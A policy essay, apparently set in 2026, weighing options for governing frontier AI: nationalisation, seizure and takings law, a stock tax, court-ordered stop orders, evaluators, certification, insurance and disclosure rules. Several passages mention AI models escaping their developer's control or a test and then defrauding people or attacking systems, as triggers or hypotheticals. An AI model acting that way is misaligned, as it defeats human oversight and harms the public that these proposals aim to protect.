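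The Cairo Review lists four events that could push Washington towards a takeover: a model with plainly dangerous abilities, a major training run that officials discover too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a Chinese breakthrough or similar shock. It also reports that a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, which the Review treats as contingency planning. In most of the four cases, the government would be acting quickly and with poor information, which are bad conditions for designing an institution that might last decades.

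### What became of the atomic monopoly

Congress has created a state monopoly on a dangerous technology before, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act moved the army's wartime bomb project to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. The government owned all fissile material (the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a chain reaction) and nearly every plant that could make it. Prospectors could still mine uranium, but they needed the commission's permission to transfer it. The act also made information about bombs and reactors secret from the moment it was created, so a physicist who worked out a weapon design at home could not lawfully publish it unless the commission released it.

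Even this monopoly needed outside contractors. General Electric ran the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. A state AI monopoly could likewise keep the present staff in their jobs, with the government as their only client.

The monopoly did not stop other countries from building the bomb. Klaus Fuchs and other spies had already passed the design to the Soviet Union. The act also cut off Britain, whose scientists had helped build the American bomb, so Britain built its own and tested it in 1952.

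The government began to allow private ownership again after eight years. It wanted civilian nuclear power and worried about falling behind other countries, so a 1954 act let companies own and operate reactors under licence. Ten years later Congress let them own the fuel as well. The closest American precedent for government ownership of a dangerous technology therefore gave way, for civilian uses, to licensed private ownership.

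After 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. By the early 1970s critics, including some of its own staff, complained that it played down doubts about reactors' emergency cooling systems. Congress separated the two jobs in 1974, when it abolished the commission and gave safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and weapons work to another agency.

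People the commission harmed also struggled to get compensation. Between 1951 and 1962 it exploded nuclear bombs above ground in Nevada, and fallout drifted over towns after it had assured residents that they were safe. In 1984 a federal judge found the government liable to ten people in a test group of cancer cases. An appeals court reversed his decision three years later because federal law protects the government from lawsuits over many policy decisions. Congress did not create a compensation scheme until 1990. A private developer would not have this immunity, so nationalising AI could remove liability, one of the few existing incentives to be careful.

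The comparison with atomic energy is flawed in several ways. A stolen model, unlike a stolen bomb design, is ready to use. Many companies depended on AI by 2026, whereas no business depended on plutonium in 1946, so a state monopoly would have to serve all of these companies or take their tools away. AI also has no equivalent of uranium ore, and secrecy would come too late for methods that researchers have been publishing for years.

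The comparison with nuclear material holds up better for computing power. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, most of them made by one Taiwanese company, TSMC, and housed in buildings that can use as much electricity as a city. Officials could count the chips and inspect the buildings. But unlike plutonium, chips can do more as algorithms improve, so a monopoly based on them would gradually weaken, and an American monopoly would depend on a factory in Taiwan from the start. The government could also control the chips without owning the laboratories, by licensing large data centres as it has licensed reactors since 1954.

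### Whether a president could seize a developer

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. No statute gave him that power, so he claimed authority under the Constitution as president and commander-in-chief. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it.

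Judges now rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in that case. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, weakest when he defies its will, and uncertain when Congress has been silent. Congress has never voted on seizing an AI company, so a president would probably claim to be in the uncertain zone. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, expects shareholders to reply that he needed Congress's approval and that the emergency was not extreme enough for him to act without it. *Youngstown* strongly supports the shareholders, because the Court ruled against the president even though a steel strike in wartime was also a serious emergency.

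*No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), a follow-up column, proposes using the Defense Production Act to take ownership of the company. The act is poorly suited to this. The original 1950 version let the president requisition some property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. The act's remaining powers, such as prioritising defence orders, would not transfer the company's shares.

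Presidents had more success when Congress supported them. Woodrow Wilson took over the railways in 1917 under a 1916 statute, and the government returned them in 1920. During the Second World War Franklin Roosevelt seized dozens of businesses, mostly over labour disputes, and in 1943 Congress gave him express power to do so. During one seizure in 1944, soldiers carried the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward out of his office. FPRI (2025) notes that for most of the past century the federal government intervened this directly in the economy only in extraordinary crises.

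These seizures were mostly temporary and the owners kept legal title, but the government still had to pay. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court held that the government had taken a mine by controlling it for about five months in 1943, and made the government cover losses from running the business.

A temporary seizure of an AI developer would be harder to undo than the government's past seizures of coal mines, because the government could return a laboratory and still keep a copy of every model. The company might then sue over the copies, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution.

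### What the owners would be owed

The takings clause of the Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use if it pays "just compensation". Courts read "public use" broadly and normally set the payment at fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Ackerman wants the owners to get nothing, but the Constitution forbids an ordinary seizure without compensation, even if Congress votes for it.

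In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Porcaro gives the same figure as the target for Anthropic's planned stock market listing. Half of a company worth that much would cost $700 billion, about 26 times as much as all the stakes the federal government acquired between January 2025 and July 2026. Those stakes, acquired in 30 deals, totalled $27 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

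A majority would cost slightly more. At the market price, 51 percent comes to $714 billion, and shareholders could argue for more because buyers usually pay a premium for control. If a court added 20 percent, the total would be about $857 billion. The government could argue for less, since the $1.4 trillion valuation partly reflects expected profits that neither company has yet made.

Porcaro describes a cheaper method. Anthropic planned to put control in two special shares with no claim on its profits. A trust would hold the share that elects most of the board, and a company belonging to the founders would hold the other, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes. A government that took only those two shares would control Anthropic while leaving nearly all of its economic value with other investors. Porcaro thinks the compensation might be well below $1.4 trillion, though probably above zero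 because control has value.

He admits that a court might be sceptical of such a novel approach. If the government then ran the company at a loss, the ordinary shareholders would also argue that it had in effect taken their property. That would be harder for them to argue than for most investors, because Anthropic warns them in advance that the trust may act against their financial interests. Anthropic adopted this structure to stop investors from overriding its safety mission, but the structure may have made the company easier for a government to capture.

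### Sanders's tax in stock

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, would require any company with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI to give the Treasury 50 percent of every class of its shares without compensation. The company would owe the shares as a one-time tax, paid in newly issued stock. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would therefore have to create 100 new ones rather than hand over 50 existing ones.

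If that company were worth $1.4 trillion, each of the 100 original shares would be worth $14 billion before the tax and $7 billion after it, assuming the tax did not change the company's total value. The original owners would still have all their shares but would have lost $700 billion. Whenever the company later issued a share to an employee, it would have to issue another to the Treasury.

The bill covers not only frontier developers but also firms that make advanced robots, run AI data centres or supply the chips for them. A conglomerate would have 90 days to separate its AI business from its other businesses, and the tax would then apply only to the AI business.

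Opponents would probably sue. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, law professors who proposed a similar tax, expect owners to argue that the tax is a taking. The government would answer that taxes are not takings, as the Supreme Court has often said. If they were, the government would have to hand back whatever it collected. Bearer-Friend and Polcz add that governments already accept some taxes in property instead of cash.

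The owners' best precedent is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). Raisin growers had to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47 percent in one year, under a programme to support prices. The Court held that this was a taking and that the government had to pay. Sanders's lawyers could argue that the bill is different because Congress would be using its taxing power and no shareholder would give up an existing share. But the bill demands a particular kind of property, voting shares, and does not let a company pay cash instead, so it looks more like the raisin programme than an ordinary tax. If the owners won, the government would owe roughly $700 billion for the company in the example, and the plan would lose its main attraction.

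The other ground is that the Constitution requires any "direct" tax, apart from an income tax, to be divided among the states in proportion to population. California has about 12 percent of Americans, so Californians would have to bear 12 percent of the tax, even if most of the companies were there. No tax on AI companies could meet that condition. The bill calls its tax an excise on AI activity, and excises are exempt from the rule. Critics would reply that the amount depends on who owns the company, not on how much AI it sells. In *Moore v. United States* (2024) the Supreme Court avoided deciding whether a tax on holdings is direct, so the result is uncertain.

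Congress could reduce the risk of a takings claim by letting companies choose between paying in cash and in stock. The Treasury would still get its money, but companies that wanted to keep the government off their boards would pay cash, so the version safest from legal challenge would also add the least oversight.

As drafted, the bill would give the public real influence. A commission of seven, with no more than four from one party, would vote the shares and choose directors for each company. Shareholders could not sue those directors for putting public safety ahead of profit. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter. With half the votes, it could block almost anything and would usually win when the other shareholders were divided.

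The plan has an odd gap on catastrophic risk, though. It bars the commission from using its votes in ways that coordinate the behaviour of competing companies. This clause is meant to prevent a cartel, but it could also stop the commission from making OpenAI and Anthropic delay dangerous models at the same time, which is what a person worried about racing would most want a common owner to do.

The promised payments are also uncertain. The bill authorises Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's value each year, or $35 billion on a $700 billion holding, about $100 for every American. But the bill does not require the fund to sell shares, and a developer that spends all its income on computing pays no dividends, so the fund might have very little cash.

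Roll Call (2026) judged in June that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The Democratic victories in November improve its chances somewhat, and its sponsors might avoid a filibuster by putting the tax in a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. They would still have to get past a presidential veto.

### Objections to a state owner

The objection that a single national project would be a single point of failure applies to mistakes as well as theft. Rival companies have reasons to find each other's errors. Amazon's researchers, for example, reported the weakness in Anthropic's Fable 5, and a monopoly would have fewer outsiders with the skill and access to do that. A state owner could keep some competition, as the Atomic Energy Commission did in 1952 when it opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore to rival Los Alamos. But both laboratories answered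 to the commission, so neither could correct its bad decisions.

A government that owned a developer might also buy its models and regulate their safety. Kalash argues that it could not do all this credibly unless the institutions involved were strictly separated, because it would be reluctant to investigate a company whose losses it shared. Hindustan Times' *The Socialist Temptation of Sam Altman* warns that even a 5 percent stake could make OpenAI too big to fail. Sanders's bill bars the fund from rescuing a failing company, but a later Congress could find the money elsewhere. Separate agencies would help, as they did for nuclear power after 1974, but the president would normally appoint the heads of both.

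Critics also expect state ownership to slow innovation. American Action Forum predicts that suppliers would compete on their connections with the White House instead of on quality. State owners do interfere for political reasons. The French government, for example, has used its stake in the carmaker Renault to prevent plant closures, as Washington did at U.S. Steel. In an AI laboratory, losing researchers might do more harm, because those who disliked working for the government could join a company abroad.

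Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast may welcome slower progress, but it helps only if the danger slows down as well. If the best researchers left for a country with weaker rules, the American project would become safer mainly because it mattered less. Harpaz (2025), in *SSRN Review & Roundup*, raises a milder version of this worry, that Bearer-Friend and Polcz's tax could hurt American competitiveness if no other country adopted it.

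Rival states might respond by tightening control over their own laboratories. The Cairo Review argues that the more Washington treats its laboratories as national security assets, the more Beijing will see them as part of the American state and bring its own under closer control. An outright seizure in China is unlikely, it argues, because Beijing can already steer companies through model registration, security reviews and the allocation of computing power, and a takeover could drive away the engineers it needs. China is more likely to respond with tighter steering and more secrecy, which would still make it harder for either country to learn about accidents in the other.

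Defenders of a government project can reply that two governments could make a deal more easily if they owned their laboratories. The United States and the Soviet Union were able to agree to limit nuclear missiles partly because no private company could build one and refuse to comply. A government with the power to order private developers to stop could also promise to halt them, but it would first have to find out what they were training.

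## Rules designed to limit the government's own power

State ownership would put every important decision about frontier AI in officials' hands. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 are instead meant to reduce the risk of catastrophe while leaving officials little discretion. Judges, auditors or insurers would make some of the decisions, and the law would limit how officials made the rest.

### Stop orders that only a judge can issue

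Anthropic confirmed in October 2026 that it was circulating a draft bill under which the government could not halt a model on its own authority. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) sets out the procedure. An outside evaluator that finds an imminent danger must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department can then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model. To get an order, it would have to show that the risk:

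1. is foreseeable and imminent;
2. threatens more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people; and
3. comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

No other department, agency or official could suspend a model's development, release or internal use, Reuters reports.

The draft bill's design mainly answers the objection that the government would overreach. When Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic, the company had to sue and wait for temporary relief. Under the bill, officials would have to take their evidence to a judge before acting, and the model would keep running while they gathered it.

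American law lets some safety officials act on a physical danger immediately but requires others to go to court first. A federal inspector cannot close a factory, even after finding an imminent danger there. The Labor Department has to ask a judge, who can issue an order lasting up to five days without first hearing the employer. A federal mine inspector, however, can immediately order everyone out of the dangerous part of a mine. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, compared the company's draft bill to the factory rule. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that some AI mistakes would be impossible to undo, so officials should be able to halt a model first and argue about it later.

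Since a judge can sign an emergency order within hours, speed may matter less than how much proof the judge demands. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thinks the draft requires far too much. In posts quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Calvin says the department would have to explain in detail why no milder step would work, and the judge would not defer to its view. The judge would also have to weigh the harm to the developer, but the draft lists nothing to weigh against that harm. If Calvin is right, officials with good reason for suspicion but little evidence would lose, and they may well be in that position when a new danger first appears. Cimino accepts that the standard must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power.

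As The News International pointed out, Anthropic would be subject to its own bill, so it benefits if the power to halt models is hard to use. Anthropic may also have influenced a rival bill. Newsquawk (2026) relayed a report by the news outlet Punchbowl that disagreements with Anthropic had held up the Senate negotiations.

Charlie Bullock offers the best defence of the draft. He called it reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it gives officials almost no power to write rules and a much narrower power to order emergency shutdowns. But those are also the powers that a president hostile to a particular AI company could most easily abuse, so someone who takes safety seriously might still choose to limit them. Anthropic had good reason to worry about such a president. Bullock also prefers the draft's rules on auditors' access to information, though he thinks new bills should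 go further than the FRONTIER Act did.

According to Cimino, the draft would not replace export controls, so it may not protect developers from another order like the one Anthropic received in June.

Anthropic (2026) suggested a better arrangement in its earlier *Advanced AI Framework*, under which an agency could act provisionally in an emergency, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. If that period were five days, a mistaken order would keep a developer's model offline for less than a week, compared with about six weeks under the FRONTIER Act, and a dangerous model would still be shut off immediately. The statute would also have to forbid a second order based on the same facts, or officials could renew the five days indefinitely.

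### Independent evaluators

A judge would learn about a model mostly from the department, which would learn about it mostly from the evaluator. Anthropic's framework would give evaluators access to the developer's most capable models and to its latest risk report, including the parts it kept from the public. They would publish a review saying whether the developer was right to keep those parts secret and whether they agreed with its estimate of the danger. The developer generally could not stop them from publishing their concerns, apart from confidential details, so an evaluator could warn the public without an official's permission.

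Using evaluators partly addresses the custody argument, because officials can learn what a model does without holding a copy. A thief could still steal the model from an evaluator with privileged access, so the framework would require evaluators to meet security standards too.

Capture is a bigger problem. Anthropic's draft bill lets developers pay their evaluators as long as the fee does not depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but evaluators, like California's auditors, may still fear losing the client. Bullock objects that the draft requires evaluators to register but not to hold a government licence, and predicts that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. The framework had already described this danger as "evaluator shopping" and suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign good ones to developers at random, or that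 a common industry fund pay them.

There is good evidence that such measures work for pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in which some factories were randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and their factories cut pollution. An AI regulator could easily copy the random assignment and the central fund. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because testers have an agreed way to measure emissions but not the danger of a model.

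In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators have since become common in proposed laws. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, which would require them, and Microsoft has suggested a similar idea, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). On November 30, Amodei published an outline for legislation that would give evaluators "employee-like access" and let the government block models that fail safety tests, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* (2026).

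The pledges give an evaluator no power over the company, which can ignore a finding or end the arrangement. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight. Miranda Bogen, who once led responsible AI work at Meta, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". A statute could supply one such tool by requiring the company, within a fixed time, to fix a serious problem or explain publicly why it had not. Officials would then only have to check whether the company had met the deadline.

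### Private governance and regulatory markets

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, rejects both nationalisation and FDA-style licensing. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he argues that no single licensing body could deal with all the risks of AI, and that such a body would concentrate too much power. He also opposes leaving developers alone. He had proposed an alternative in 2025, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The government would authorise private bodies to certify AI developers, but no official would decide whether a particular model could go on sale. Any developer could apply for certification, and those that met the private body's heightened standard of care would gain protection from lawsuits over what their customers did with their models.

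Ball compares developers to telephone companies, which fraud victims cannot sue merely because the criminal used a phone. The protection would not cover a developer's own failures. He thinks a developer probably should face lawsuits if its model escaped from a test and started defrauding people. OpenAI could therefore still have been sued over the attack on Hugging Face.

Certification rewards developers by removing liability, so few would seek it if courts rarely held them responsible for their customers' crimes. If courts often did, the protection would attract developers but prevent many victims from recovering damages from them. Competition between certifiers could also let developers shop for the most lenient one, as with evaluators, a danger Ball recognises. One remedy would be for the government to cancel every protection granted by a certifier it struck off for being too lenient,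 which would give developers a good reason to avoid lax certifiers.

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed a compulsory version in 2019, called "regulatory markets". The government would set a target, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that could show how they would achieve it. Every company would have to hire one of them. These regulators would compete to find cheaper methods, and the government would take away the licence of any that missed the target. Officials would only have to judge results, so they would not need to understand the technology as well as the companies do.

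Judging regulators by results works best when harm is frequent enough to count. A careless regulator of self-driving cars will have more crashes on its record within months. But if the target is "no catastrophes", a careless regulator and a careful one will both have perfect records until the first catastrophe, and the careless one will probably be cheaper. The government would have to measure something more common, such as how often models escape from tests or how often hired hackers get past the models' safeguards.

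Hadfield was also one of the experts who advised Governor Newsom on the recommendations he published on November 18, 2026. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the recommendations would have California set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. That is closer to a regulatory market than the voluntary scheme California had just adopted. The recommendations would also let the state shut down models immediately in an emergency, so their purpose is not mainly to limit officials.

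Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested copying the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers. Almost every brokerage firm must belong to FINRA and help pay for it, and a federal agency approves its rules. Having only one such body would stop AI developers from shopping for a lenient overseer, but they would fund the only one they had. Ramzanali and Lenhart, who would prefer a new public agency, note in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026) that Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive all praised the idea.

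### Liability and insurance

Lawsuits need no regulator, because a victim sues and a judge or jury decides whether the developer was careless. Ball calls this America's default way of governing frontier AI. It is expensive, since by most estimates only about half the money goes to victims and the rest goes to lawyers and other costs. In a federal scheme for people injured by vaccines, an estimated 85 percent of the money goes to victims.

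The harder problem is harm larger than the firm's assets. If the $1 trillion firm's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $20 trillion in damage, the average cost to society is $20 billion. The firm can lose only what it has, so its average loss is $1 billion. If a $5 billion precaution would remove the danger, society should want it, but the firm's shareholders would save money on average by refusing.

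In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts make up the difference with punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked a disaster. Suppose the firm's carelessness also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing an accident that does $100 million in damage. To make the firm face the missing $19 billion, a court would have to add $190 billion to the award for that accident. The firm could afford it, but the award would be 1,900 times the actual damage, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten times the damage or more will be constitutional. The jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen, which forecasters cannot agree on.

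Compulsory insurance would add a party with a financial reason to be strict, since an insurer may have to pay for a danger it overlooks, while an evaluator may keep a client by overlooking it. This is a good answer to capture, but only up to the limit of the policy, because an insurer that has sold $10 billion of cover loses the same amount whether the damage is $10 billion or $10 trillion.

Insurers also base prices on past losses, and there have been no AI catastrophes to provide that data. Ball recalls that in the 1980s uncertainty about liability left vaccine makers, day-care providers and even towns unable to afford insurance or to get it at all. If the law required frontier developers to carry insurance that nobody would sell, the requirement would amount to a ban on frontier development, even though no legislator had voted for one.

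Congress faced a similar difficulty with nuclear power in 1957 and passed the Price-Anderson Act. Today each nuclear site carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute, which brings the total to more than $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that total, which leaves the public to bear any losses above it. A shared fund of this kind would give AI developers a reason to report a reckless competitor, because they would have to help pay for its accidents.

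Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an essay calling for licensing, argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all depend on somebody being able to pay for the harm afterwards. Nobody could pay for extinction, but the largest developers could pay for many disasters at the $1 billion threshold used in the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft. Liability can therefore be useful for the smaller disasters among those that legislators call catastrophic.

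### Separating the safety regulator from the users of AI

A safety regulator would learn about flaws in AI models that a spy agency would like to exploit, and might receive conversations that the police would like to read. A legal wall would forbid the regulator to pass on either. US aviation has had a limited version of this since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers can send confidential reports of safety problems to NASA, which removes names before the regulator, the FAA, sees the reports.

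Washington has so far done the reverse with AI by giving the NSA the lead in the June order's model reviews. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) also proposes that defence and intelligence agencies help set hazard levels for AI, and *Check Before Launch*, from the think tank Third Way, proposes that safety evaluators consult the intelligence community. There is good reason to involve these agencies, because they have secret information about weapons that civilian testers lack.

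A wall between intelligence agencies and the regulator could let information pass only to the regulator. Intelligence officers could tell the regulator what to test for, but the regulator could not give them models, details of unrepaired flaws or users' messages, and would have to report flaws to the developer. This would answer much of the custody argument as it applies to testing. However, misunderstandings about the wall could prevent legitimate cooperation. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 found that confusion about a wall between intelligence and criminal investigators had kept an FBI agent from joining the search for one of the future hijackers.

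Congress can also lift limits on data sharing when people most need them. In 1942 it suspended the confidentiality of census records for the war, and the following year the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area. Limits on collection are safer than limits on sharing, because an AI regulator that had never collected users' messages would have none to hand over in such an emergency.

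Sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless Congress renews it, are another way to limit power. Under the House draft of June 2026, audit and transparency duties would have ended after three years, along with the freeze on the broadest state powers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. It would make more sense for the power to halt models to expire while the duty to publish test results continued. A duty to publish gives officials little to abuse, and if it had an expiry date, the industry could end it just by blocking a renewal vote. Even if the power to halt models expired, officials might keep using it for a while, as they did with surveillance under Section 702 after it lapsed. Third Way suggests putting time limits on individual decisions to block a model, which does not depend on a future Congress.

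Public reporting makes abuse easier to detect. The White House has said it will keep the framework for its model reviews secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, accepts that the tests may need to be classified, but points out that the thresholds in export rules, such as the strength of an encryption program, have long been public. In *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 Hyperdimensional post marked as not giving OpenAI's views, Ball wrote that the voluntary reviews had become licensing in practice, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to pass.

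A statute could make officials publish every order, with its legal basis and as much of the evidence as secrecy allows. That would not reveal informal pressure, such as the government's request that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6, so Congress could also require developers to disclose any official request to delay or restrict a model. A company that was afraid to complain could then say that the law required it to disclose the request.

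All these limits presuppose a regulator with defined powers, and opponents may reply that having no regulator would be safer. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, uses the June shutdown to argue that having one is safer. Amazon's chief executive passed his researchers' findings to the Treasury Secretary, and within about a day the Commerce Department had restricted a competitor's models. It is unclear whether anyone independent had checked the findings. Rasser considers this a form of capture and wants a statutory agency with emergency powers and safeguards against industry influence. As an investor in Anthropic, Amazon had little reason to want the shutdown, but companies with worse motives could use the same informal route.

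### Voluntary promises and limits that outsiders can check

The agreement that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House on September 29, 2026 is the weakest of these designs. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* describes four promises by each AI developer: to set up "robust internal controls" on its models, to give an internal team the authority to apply them, to hire an outside auditor, and to have an independent committee of its board oversee the team and read the auditor's reports. The developer chooses the auditor, who needs no licence.

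Cato, a libertarian think tank, likes this flexibility. It suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, which can punish companies for deceiving the public, might act against a company that broke its promise. But a company that publicly withdrew its promise would not be deceiving anyone, and "robust" is vague enough to make a breach hard to prove. Cato also complains that the accord does not say when, how or on what grounds the government may intervene. The accord therefore gives officials no new power but leaves them free to use export controls and private pressure as before.

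Two law professors, Martin and Kelly (2026), made a more demanding proposal in Just Security that November. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that the law can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that people can verify, report and independently audit. Such limits are attractive because whether a developer has broken one is a question of fact. Examples would include a cap on the computing power used in a training run, or the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei has suggested before a powerful new model can help build its successor. Officials would find it hard to invent a violation of either rule by a developer they disliked, or to deny one by a developer they favored.

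The features auditors can check may not be the ones that make a model dangerous. Schuett and colleagues recommend that regulators start with broad principles and move towards specific rules later, because specific rules go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. But broad principles require officials to judge whether a developer has done enough, which gives them back much of the discretion these designs try to remove. Verifiable limits work better for well-understood precautions, such as isolating a test from the internet, than for dangers nobody can yet measure.

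| Design | Custody objection | Capture objection | Overreach objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop orders only from a judge | Strong answer: officials need no copy of the model | Weak: developers can lobby for a very high bar | Strong, if officials cannot use export controls instead |
| Independent evaluators | Fairly strong, if evaluators are secure | Weak if developers choose and pay them; better with random assignment | Fairly strong: officials do not write the findings |
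| Private certification with legal protection | Strong | Weak: developers choose their certifier | Strong: no official approves models |
| Regulatory markets | Strong | Good only where the government can measure results | Fairly strong, though officials license the regulators |
| Liability and insurance | Strong | Strong up to the firm's assets or the policy limit | Strong: courts and insurers decide |
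| Wall around the regulator | Strong until Congress removes it | None | Partial: limits the use of information, not of orders |
| Sunset clauses | Weak | Mixed: industry can block renewal | Partial: old powers may outlast the law |
| Public reporting | Weak | Fairly strong: outsiders can see favours | Good for formal orders, weaker for private pressure |
| White House accord | Strong: officials receive no models | Weak: developers choose their auditors | Weak: existing powers remain |
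| Limits that outsiders can verify | Strong | Fairly strong once the limits are law | Strong, but only for what auditors can check |
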